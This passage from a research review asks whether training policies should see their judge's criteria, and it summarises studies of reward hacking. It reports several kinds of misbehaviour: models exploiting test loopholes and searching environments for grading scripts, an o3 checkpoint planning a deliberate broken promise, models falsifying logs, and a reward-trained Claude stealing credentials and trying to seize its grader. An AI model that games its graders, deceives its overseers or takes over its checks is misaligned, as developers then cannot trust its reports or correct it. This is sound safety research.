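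These results suggest that a developer with a weak judge gains more from improving it than from hiding how it works. The policy's capability may matter more when gaming takes ingenuity. A small model can make a plausible arithmetic mistake without information about what the judge checks, but exploiting software tests usually requires some understanding of how they work.

### Learning what hidden tests accept

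In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied whether a policy gains such an understanding from reward alone. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems. The model saw only the problem statements, and its reward came from hidden tests. These tests were incomplete and had three known loopholes. One loophole let the model pass a test by answering with an object that registers as equal to whatever it is compared with, including the right answer. A complete set of tests provided the gold score.

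To find out what the policy knew, Beigi and colleagues paused training at intervals and showed it a fixed set of problems with proposed programs. They asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a specific way for it to pass while failing the task. Two other language models scored the replies. Each ability, and then the gaming itself, crossed a set threshold in this order:

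1. At about step 27, the policy could assess whether a program was correct.
2. At about step 47, it could predict what limited tests would accept.
3. At about step 103, it could explain how a wrong program might pass.
4. At about step 164, at least a quarter of its own programs were hacks, meaning that they scored 80% or more on the training tests and less than 10% on the complete tests.

The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy pass rate rose to 0.86. By the end, about 65% of the policy's programs were hacks.

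The replies also helped to predict gaming while it was still rare. Beigi and colleagues compared training checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) at which fewer than 5% of programs were hacks. Twenty steps later, the hack rate was 5% where the policy had shown little understanding of the loopholes and 37% where it had shown a lot.

The policy's written reasoning changed in a similar way. In one example, it described the object that equals everything as a legitimate solution at step 40. By step 140, it wrote that using the object didn't solve the problem but would still pass the tests. A monitor reading this reasoning would have missed some of what the policy knew, because about a third of the policy's ability to explain loopholes when asked didn't appear in the reasoning it wrote while solving problems.

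The policy may have thought about a limited evaluator and how to get past it only because the questions included both. But the questions were the same throughout, so they don't explain why the replies improved. A separate test supports the idea that this understanding contributed to the gaming. When Beigi and colleagues removed the patterns of internal activity associated with all three abilities, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding tasks fell only from 61% to 59%. The intervention also made the policy fail more tasks outright, which would be a drawback in using it to prevent gaming.

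Around step 180, when about 40% of the policy's programs were hacks, the researchers copied the policy and continued training each copy with a different reward. They didn't tell any of the copies about the change.

- For three copies, they closed two of the three loopholes. Each copy moved to the one that was left, which accounted for 85–91% of its hacks after 60 steps. Its explanations of that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using the loophole more.
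- One copy got the gold score as its reward. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but it could still explain the loopholes almost as well as before.
- Another copy trained on the gold score for 80 steps and then returned to the flawed tests. It took only 22 steps to reach a hack rate of 25%, compared with 164 in the original run.
- One copy got random rewards. Its understanding of the loopholes, as measured by the questions, fell back to about where it had been before the gaming began.

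The first three copies read nothing about the new tests but learned which loophole still earned reward. Keeping a patch secret from policies like these would probably delay gaming only briefly. Results from the copies trained on the gold score suggest that what a policy has learned about an overseer can outlast the behaviour it led to. If so, a developer who goes back to an old set of tests can't assume that the policy has lost what it learned about their weaknesses.

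Smaller models hacked less after the same training, with hack rates of 8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. This supports the idea that capability matters more for loopholes in code than for plausible mistakes in arithmetic. Still, models don't always use the loopholes they understand. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions scored highest in this comparison on the questions about loopholes, but its hack rate of 48% was lower than those of the other instruction-trained models.

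### Reasoning about graders in larger models

Researchers at OpenAI have seen related behaviour in much larger training runs. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined a stage of training for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms that are not part of the scenario the model has been given. For example, a model might consider whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code, or whether a grader is looking for certain keywords.

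Metagaming became more common during this stage, in tests of both capability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks. In one test, where the model could falsify a log, metagaming increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase was not just a result of the model writing more. The model also became more likely to search its working environment for a grader it assumed was there.

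How much the model reasoned about the evaluation also depended on the incentive in the task. In one test, the prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain level would prevent its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training in this version, but not in a version where scoring below that level would prevent deployment. This suggests that the model reasoned about the evaluation more when doing so could change what it should do.

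Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the model could be wrong about what earns reward. It might correctly recognise an alignment test in which it should refuse a dangerous instruction, but conclude that the grader rewards obedience. Telling the model the real standard could then make it behave better. Keeping the grader secret gives the developer less control over what the model believes about it.

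Later alignment training reduced metagaming only from 62.1% to 58.3% of cases in a test based on an impossible coding task. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had adopted better motives in the log test or had just stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. If it had stopped writing it down, a developer who reads the reasoning would underestimate how much the model considers its graders.

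Gaming did not necessarily increase with metagaming. During the capability training, the model took misaligned actions at a high rate in many of the alignment tests. But in the test that let it give a safety board false survey answers, that rate showed no clear overall increase, even as the model reasoned more about oversight. Successful reward hacking also remained very rare across the training tasks. The model's written reasoning often didn't make clear why it had acted as it did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents in a July 2026 security incident seemed motivated mainly to learn how they were scored.

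The o3 results can't show whether a belief about the grader changes behaviour, because the beliefs and the policy developed together during training. Testing that requires changing the belief separately, as Højmark and colleagues do with invented documents about what graders reward.

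## Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues change a model's beliefs about its grader by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new text. They fine-tune two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. The two sets give the grader opposite preferences. Both copies then do the same tasks. If the model ignores its grader, the two copies should behave similarly.

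### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Most of the documents concern small choices in Python code. For example, a programmer can build a list in one compact line, called a list comprehension, or add the items one at a time in a loop. Neither is more correct, so a model has little reason to switch except to match someone's preference. The other choices are between single and double quotation marks, and between catching errors and letting them stop the program.

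The procedure for list comprehensions runs as follows:

1. The researchers describe a world in which OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions.
2. A language model breaks this description into separate facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. The researchers produce an equally large set of documents in which another authority, such as the users of language models, prefers loops.
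4. They fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets, about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in total.
5. They fine-tune the other copy on documents in which the grader prefers loops and users prefer list comprehensions.
6. Both copies solve the same programming problems, with nothing in the prompt about anyone's preferences, and the researchers count how often each copy uses list comprehensions.

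The documents describe what the grader and users prefer, but never show a model acting on those preferences. If they did, a copy might simply imitate the models it had read about.

The researchers added the opposing authority after early experiments with documents that described only one. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional EU regulation that required list comprehensions. The model used list comprehensions because it concluded that the leadership would want its code to comply. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Similarly, a model that cares only about its users could learn that the grader likes list comprehensions, infer that users probably do too, and start using them.

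The table uses made-up numbers to show how an opposing authority makes it possible to tell the two motives apart. Suppose a model that wants to please someone uses list comprehensions in 90% of its answers when it thinks that person prefers list comprehensions, and in 20% when it thinks they prefer loops. Each entry is the difference between the two copies' rates of using list comprehensions, in percentage points.

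| What the model cares about | Documents describe only the grader | Documents also give users the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|
| Its own taste | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasing users | +70 | −70 |
| Pleasing the grader | +70 | +70 |

In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers call this difference the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other authority prefers its opposite − rate of f when their preferences are swapped

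Here f is a feature such as list comprehensions. For the model whose goal is to please the grader, the gap is 90 − 20 = 70 points. A gap of zero doesn't prove that a model ignores its grader, because a model that weighted the grader and users equally would also have one.

Højmark and colleagues compare the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. They expected the law to have the least influence on a model writing code, so it serves as a control.

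### Models with known aims

The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained one version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On 100 short Python problems, each version's gaps favoured the authority it was trained to please. On list comprehensions, for instance, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users.

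The check worked less well on three other sets of coding tests, where the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to how they trained that version. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the training moved it towards users on every set of tests.

They also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both models, gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, had learned to pass by editing the test files. On list comprehensions, the average grader gap against the three other authorities was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that hacked its tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. During training, Redwood's researchers also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to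 seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly.

Training on one kind of exploit seems to have given gpt-oss-120b a general tendency to pursue what it believes its grader rewards. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a model that had only learned a habit of editing test files would not have changed how it writes lists because of them. Kimi K2.5 may have learned something closer to a habit, though the documents may also have affected it less because they were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi K2.5 comes from another company. The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b suggests that beliefs about a grader can affect a model without any deliberate training in reward hacking.

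### Early and late in o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, the stage in which reasoning about graders became more common. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding choices and two directions. They measured coding style on 14 sets of tests. Ten sets placed the coding task inside a conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but only the style of the code counted towards the result.

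Averaged over all the tests, the grader gap against each of the three other authorities grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The estimated probability that it grew was almost 1 in each case. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. Those gaps should have grown too if the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

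The gap between the grader and users clearly grew on the short Python problems, but on a set of tests involving ethical dilemmas it more likely shrank than grew.

Memory might also explain some of the growth. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences about equally well, but the later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often while they worked. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only answers whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly, and the average gap still grew. This left few answers to compare, since at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers qualified on any of the ten added sets.

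Another possibility is that a model that is better at programming associates coding more closely with grading than with users or company leaders. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but haven't done so yet. They think this association is unlikely to explain everything, because the gap also grew on tests other than routine programming.

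### When honesty depends on the grader

No one cares much about quotation marks, so the researchers also wrote documents about honesty. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps these preferences.

In the test, each copy of the model gets a coding task that requires a file-editing tool. It needs administrator rights to use the tool, and a supervisor will grant them only if it promises never to use the tool. It can keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break its promise and finish. The table shows how often the copies broke their promise.

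| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both versions, the late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded and went against the leadership. In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one.

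For coding style, Højmark and colleagues usually measure the gap in log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were 0.87/0.13 ≈ 6.7 under one belief and 0.09/0.91 ≈ 0.1 under the other, a ratio of about 68. For the early checkpoint, the ratio was about 2. The gaps in log-odds are the natural logarithms of these ratios, 4.2 and 0.75.

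Before fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Documents about a flawed grader that rewards finishing the task therefore made little difference, perhaps because the model had already come to expect such a grader during training. Almost all the change came from documents about a grader that rewards honesty, and these made the model much more honest.

The documents may also have made the model more honest by drawing its attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect this because the early checkpoint broke its promise less often after fine-tuning on either version than before. But both versions discuss honesty, so this can't explain the 78-point difference between the late checkpoint's two copies.

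Honesty that depends on a belief about the grader could disappear when the belief changes. If the late checkpoint believes nobody is grading it, or that a new grader rewards only finished work, it may no longer keep a promise.

### The case for ordinary task inference

Adapting to a grader can be an ordinary way to work out what a task requires. Developers build graders to reward what they want, so what a grader rewards is evidence of what its developer wants. If a model learns that its grader rewards list comprehensions and starts using them, it may be trying to write the code its developer wants.

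Højmark and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that a model with no interest in reward could reasonably infer users' preferences from the grader's, whatever method the researchers used to change its beliefs. They reply that the opposing authority addresses this, because a model that has learned that users prefer loops can't be writing list comprehensions to please them.

This reply works only if the model has the users' preference in mind when it writes the code. The o3 checkpoints could usually state the other authority's preference when asked, but while working on the coding tests they reasoned almost exclusively about the grader's preferences. In one transcript, a late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but did not recall that the leadership liked double ones. A model that remembers only the grader's preference could still take it as a guide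 to what everyone wants.

Selective recall might itself be a symptom of reward-seeking. The researchers found a similar pattern in the version of gpt-oss-120b they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After they fine-tuned it on documents about conflicting preferences, it correctly recalled the leadership's preference almost every time but the EU law's only 27% of the time. When they fine-tuned the same model on the EU law documents alone, it recalled the law's preference every time. The model could therefore learn the law's preference, but the leadership's preference tended to displace it.

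A model might also trust the grader over the leadership's stated wishes, as an employee might conclude from a bonus scheme that a company cares more about sales than its mission statement suggests. This would be a reasonable way to settle a conflict over quotation marks, where both instructions are harmless.

The model's behavior is harder to defend when it makes a promise it intends to break. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure. It considered whether the task was testing for this, decided that the grader would run unit tests instead, and planned to make the promise and break it. In its reasoning, it called this "explicit deception". The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

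In another selected example, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A checkpoint from late in training answered 4. Trying to infer the task does not explain this answer well, because the user had stated the task.

### Stating the grader's preference in the prompt

A judge's comment usually reaches the policy through the prompt rather than through thousands of documents. Højmark and colleagues also tried using the prompt. In a note added to each short Python problem, they told the model that the grader rewarded one style and another authority preferred the opposite. They then swapped the preferences and measured the gap between the two versions.

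The models often ignored the note and went straight to the problem, so the researchers added an instruction to think about each authority's preferences. The table gives the gaps when the note was in the user's message, averaged over the three coding choices.

| Model | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Early o3 checkpoint | 56 points | 50 points |
| Late o3 checkpoint | 69 points | 48 points |
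| GPT-5.5 | 17 points | 5 points |

Both o3 checkpoints largely followed the grader's stated preference, but the late checkpoint wasn't consistently more responsive. When the note was in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had larger gaps.

GPT-5.5 responded much more strongly to a note in the developer's instructions than to one in the user's message. Its response also depended on signs that it was being tested. The researchers began half the problems with a tag naming the task "subtle_bug", to prompt models to reason about whether they were being evaluated. With the note in the user's message, GPT-5.5's gaps were 40 points against users and 19 against the leadership without the tag, but −5 and −9 with it. In one transcript, its reasoning raised the possibility that the grader's preference was a "trap" to see if it would put grading ahead of OpenAI.

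Højmark and colleagues conclude that adding notes to a prompt can reveal reward-seeking but can't be used to rank models by it. They think the late checkpoint is more reward-seeking than the early one, but that its reasoning about tests hides this. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps. They acknowledge that the prompt results would look much the same if reward-seeking hadn't grown, and rely on the document experiments to decide between the two explanations.

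A developer deciding whether to show a policy its judge's comments instead needs to know how the policy will respond to text in its prompt, including any suspicion the text arouses. The prompt experiments are more relevant to this question than the document experiments, though they are worse at measuring a general disposition. The prompt experiments suggest that a policy may ignore a disclosed criterion, follow it, or deliberately do the opposite, depending on where the criterion appears and what else is in the prompt.

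Neither kind of experiment closely resembles showing a model a judge's reasons. The documents and notes describe a grader's general preferences, whereas a judge's comment is about one answer and may explain how to improve it. The model may also have good reason to trust the comment, especially if following earlier comments has raised its score.

The o3 checkpoints in the document experiments came from a single training run and had no safety training, so a released model might give the grader less weight. The researchers also needed many rounds of adjustment before the documents reliably affected the models' work. They searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected the documents were fake and found one, but more capable models may be harder to convince.

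### Reading about reward hacking

Training on documents can also change how much a model games its graders. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues fine-tuned several of Anthropic's models, each on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as always following the user's intent. Neither set contained examples of a model hacking a task.

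The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cut corners, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. In the largest model, documents about a Claude that hacks raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and documents about a Claude that doesn't lowered it to 3.5%. After reading about a Claude that hacks, the model also reasoned about maximising reward in 7.3% of its answers, up from 0.5%. Reward hacking changed in the same directions in Haiku, a smaller model, but the results for some other models were less consistent.

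The documents described Claude's character, so the models may have been acting out a description of themselves. Højmark and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by never describing how models behave. The experiment with the Claude documents is therefore better evidence of how a model acquires a tendency to hack than of how it uses information about its grader.

One test did reveal the grader. The researchers gave Haiku simple programming problems along with the code that would run and score its answer. The code had a flaw that let a submitted program replace the test function, and comments in the code explained it. The model tried to exploit the flaw in only 0.02% of cases. After reading about a Claude that hacks, it tried in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. Explaining the loophole made almost no difference because the model had so little tendency to exploit it.

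Further training of the kind Anthropic gives its released models reduced this behaviour to about zero and weakened the milder effects. But the documents could still affect how models responded to later training. Hu and colleagues took models that showed little reward-seeking and trained them in a simple environment that encouraged hacking. All of them learned to hack more, and those previously trained on documents about a Claude that hacks became substantially more reward-seeking. Hu and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and their models are much weaker than current ones.

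Marks, Treutlein and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) comes closer to testing what happens when a model is told about its grader. The researchers trained a model on documents describing features that reward models wrongly favour. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also began to exploit others that it had only read about. One explanation is that exploiting a few errors taught the model to please reward models, so it began to use whatever else it knew about them. If so, a published list of a judge's flaws could have little effect on a policy until training rewards the policy for exploiting one of them, after which it might try the rest.

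In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples in which the prompt states how an answer will be scored and the metric is easy to exploit. Such training can teach a model to treat any stated metric as a target. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, cite this work as evidence that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment. They also found that a model hacked less when its prompt included a set of principles against reward hacking. They tested this on coding tasks whose faulty tests the model could pass only by cheating.

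### Which models respond

The experiments suggest that information about a grader changes a model's behaviour more when the model is more reward-seeking. This is partly true by definition, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader. But their experiments also provide evidence about where this sensitivity comes from, since it grew during o3's capability training and was much greater in the gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to hack its tests. In the prompt experiments, however, the late o3 checkpoint was not consistently more responsive than the early one.

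Greater sensitivity also makes good information more useful. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early one. A developer with a strongly reward-seeking policy therefore has the most to gain from disclosing sound criteria and the most to lose from disclosing flawed ones. Much of the gain may be limited to situations in which the policy expects to be graded.

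The effect of disclosure could also change during a training run. Suppose a judge's comments reveal that it gives long answers higher scores. This may not affect the policy at first, but the policy may start padding its answers as training makes it more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the grader gap during training as an early warning that the grader is rewarding unintended behaviour. A developer could use the same measurement to detect when comments were becoming riskier to show. A small gap would be weak reassurance, though, because poorly designed documents can also produce one.

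Withholding information may not stop a reward-seeking model from getting it. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched their working environment for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys in about a quarter to a third of the attempts in which they could run commands. A forum post, *training a misaligned reward seeker*, reports more extreme behaviour from Hacker-Opus, a Claude model trained to hack its rewards. In a simulation based on the July 2026 security incident, Hacker-Opus stole credentials, tried to fetch the answer key from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to take control of the grader. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

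## Showing the policy its rubric or the judge's comments

The invented documents described what a grader likes in general. A rubric is much more specific, because it lists what the answer to one question should contain and how many points each item earns. Several groups have trained policies on rubric scores, some with the rubric in the policy's prompt and some without. Developers face a similar choice.

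### How a rubric becomes a reward

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, give an example rubric for a request to introduce the idea of reinforcement learning. An answer earns 3 points for a step-by-step analysis with a complete structure, and 6 points for explaining the agent, the environment and the reward. It loses 7 points if it confuses the roles of environment and reward. The judge decides whether each criterion applies, and the reward is

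reward = sum of the points of all criteria that apply / sum of all positive points

| Answer | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Well structured, explains all three elements correctly | 3 + 6 | 1.00 |
| Explains them correctly without the structure | 6 | 0.67 |
| Well structured, never explains them | 3 | 0.33 |
| Well structured, explains them but confuses two | 3 + 6 − 7 | 0.22 |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different formula. An answer also earns credit for each fault it avoids, and its total is divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the points, which is 16 here. The four answers then score 1.00, 0.81, 0.63 and 0.56. GRPO treats the two formulas alike because its normalisation removes differences in scale and offset.

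In both versions, points earned on one criterion can offset points lost on another. A medical rubric may have 30 criteria, and a policy that misses the only urgent one can recover the lost points by meeting easy ones.

### Hacking a rubric that only the judge sees

Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical and science questions. The policy saw only the user's message, not the judge's rubric, so any hacking arose without disclosure. They distinguish two ways a rising score can mislead. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

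To measure the judge's errors, the researchers had three stronger models grade the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the main 7-billion-parameter policy.

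Most of the mistakes were ordinary. A judge accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted an answer that only addressed the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

A stronger judge did not fix the gaps in the rubric. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when grading without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something,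 and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in a 4-billion-parameter policy that answered medical questions without seeing the rubric. Training raised its rubric score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria that training had not used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria concern whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating clearly that the user needs emergency care. A language model graded the answers against these criteria, and it agreed with individual physicians slightly less than the average physician did. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained policy's answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a clear preference.

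The policy's answers were about four times as long after training as before. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

The researchers could see this incentive before training. They edited the untrained policy's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all. Naming items is easier for a language model than clinical judgement, so the easiest way for the policy to raise its reward is to name more items rather than give better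 advice, whether or not it has read the rubric.

When the researchers made the answers 42% shorter, the score on the physicians' criteria stayed almost the same, at 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. The score rose to 34.9 when they sorted the criteria into a few groups, without rewording them, and gave credit only if all the criteria in a group were met. It rose to 36.7 when the judge read the whole list and gave one overall mark. Adding up separate points therefore accounts for part of the loss, but both versions remained far below the untrained policy. The problem also depends on the task, since the same kind of training improved creative and practical writing by most measures.

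Hiding the rubric did little to slow this. In a repeat of the medical runs, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, or about 25,000 answers.

### What changes when the rubric is in view

Mahmoud and colleagues also had their policies answer with the rubric in the prompt, though not during training. The prompt told the policy to follow the criteria closely without mentioning them, and to stay truthful if a criterion required a falsehood. With this prompt, the policy scored 0.75 out of 1 on medical questions and 0.65 on science questions before any training, according to the three stronger models. The policies trained with the weak judge never scored that high without the rubric.

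The untrained policy could therefore meet most of the criteria once it was shown them. But many criteria state a particular fact that the answer should include, so the rubric may have supplied part of the answer as well as the standard for grading it. The three models graded these answers only against the rubric, so the result shows how far disclosure can raise the proxy score, but not how it affects the quality of the answers.

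The same experiment shows how much of a hidden rubric the reward conveys. Mahmoud and colleagues took answers that the policy had written with the rubric in view and calculated how likely the policy would have been to write them without it. Their measure is the average difference in log-probability per token:

gap = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric

If a token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 25% without it, its contribution is ln(0.25) − ln(0.5) ≈ −0.69. A gap of zero would mean the rubric did not change how likely the policy was to write these answers.

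With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, so the policy increasingly wrote as if it had read the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking or widened again partway through, while the judge's scores continued to rise. The policy apparently learned much of what it would have learned from the rubric from an accurate judge's scores alone. This was true of a weak judge's scores only up to a point, after which the policy was probably learning the judge's mistakes. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the stronger models' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), so a developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

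### Showing the criteria and then withdrawing them

Zhou and colleagues put the rubric in the prompt during training to solve a different problem: a policy may never produce a good answer to a hard question by itself, which leaves GRPO nothing good to reinforce. Their method, RuscaRL, gives the policy some of the criteria early in training and then takes them away. If the policy writes G answers to a question, the share of the criteria that it sees when writing answer i is

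share = 1 / (1 + e^(α(t − t₀))) × (G − i) / (G − 1)

Here t is the fraction of training completed, t₀ is the value of t at which the first factor reaches one half, and α controls how sharply that factor falls. For their main model, the researchers set G to 8, t₀ to 0.2 and α to 125.

Suppose a rubric has 14 criteria. Early in training, the prompt for the first answer contains all 14, the prompt for the second contains 12, and so on down to none for the eighth. The second factor produces these differences, which keep the answers varied enough for GRPO to compare them. A fifth of the way through training, the numbers have halved to 7, 6, 5 and so on, and at 24% the criteria have practically disappeared. Training makes five passes through 4,500 medical questions, with 64 questions per step, so the numbers halve by the end of the first pass. The policy therefore sees criteria for most questions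 about once, then answers the same questions four more times without them.

The update also leaves the criteria out of the prompt. GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. RuscaRL calculates both probabilities as if the prompt had contained only the question, because users will not supply a rubric. The table compares this choice with two alternatives. Its starting ratios are for a hypothetical token with a probability of 20% when the prompt includes the criteria and 1% when it doesn't.

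| Current policy's probability | Writing policy's probability | Starting ratio | Score on HealthBench-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without criteria | Without criteria | 1 | 56.4 |
| Without criteria | With criteria | 0.05 | 44.8 |
| With criteria | With criteria | 1 | 45.7 |

The method in the first row worked best, although it is not a valid statistical correction. The second is the statistically correct way to train a policy for plain questions on answers it wrote with help, but it gives little weight to tokens the policy would rarely choose without help, which are the ones it most needs to learn. Zhou and colleagues attribute its lower score to the high variance of the ratios it uses. The third trains the policy to answer well when it can see the criteria, and less of that carries over to plain questions.

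This choice matters for disclosure because the criteria keep affecting the policy after they are gone from the prompt. The update would teach the policy to do unprompted whatever a visible criterion had led it to do, whether that was writing a better explanation or adding padding that raised the judge's score.

### Gains, and scores that could reveal gaming

The next table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HealthBench-500 consists of 500 medical questions, each with its own rubric, that Zhou and colleagues kept out of training. LLMEval-Med uses checklists written by medical experts, and MedQA is a multiple-choice test.

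| Training | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 |
| Rubric hidden | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| Rubric always in the prompt | 36.8 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| Rubric shown, then withdrawn | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.5 |

Showing the rubric throughout training was worse than hiding it, and showing it briefly was better than either. Zhou and colleagues think that a policy that always has the criteria comes to depend on them and pays less attention to the question. Two other comparisons support this explanation. Removing the rubric early and suddenly worked better than phasing it out slowly over the whole run, and giving the eight answers different numbers of criteria worked better than giving them all the full list.

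RuscaRL also moved the policy further from its original behaviour. On the test questions, 321 of its answers had tokens that were on average more than twice as likely after training as before, compared with 45 when the rubric was hidden. The method is designed to do this, but in principle a visible rubric could lead a policy to a loophole in the same way.

The scores don't show whether the policy gamed its rubric. HealthBench-500 uses the same kind of rubric as the training, so an answer padded with relevant items could score well on both. A multiple-choice test doesn't reward padding, but it also can't detect padding in open-ended answers.

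One of Zhou and colleagues' robustness tests addresses the question more directly. They damaged the training rubrics in several ways, trained policies on them with and without RuscaRL, and tested the policies on HealthBench-500 with its rubrics intact. The damaged rubrics serve as the proxy, and the intact ones as a somewhat better standard. If showing a policy a flawed rubric encourages it to exploit the flaws, the damage should hurt policies trained with RuscaRL more than those trained without it.

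| Training rubric | Hidden | Shown, then withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Half the criteria deleted | 43.2 | 48.1 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| All points reversed in sign | 4.3 | 8.2 |

Deleting half the criteria lowered the score by 8.8 points when the rubric was hidden and by 8.3 when the policy had seen it. The policy that had seen the damaged rubric never ended up worse than the one that hadn't. This is some evidence against the idea that brief disclosure makes a flawed rubric more harmful. But random deletions may not create an easy loophole, and even the intact rubrics may reward padding. In the last row, both policies learned to do the opposite of what the developer wanted and ended far below the untrained score of 23.4, which shows the limits of the method.

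### A less successful reproduction

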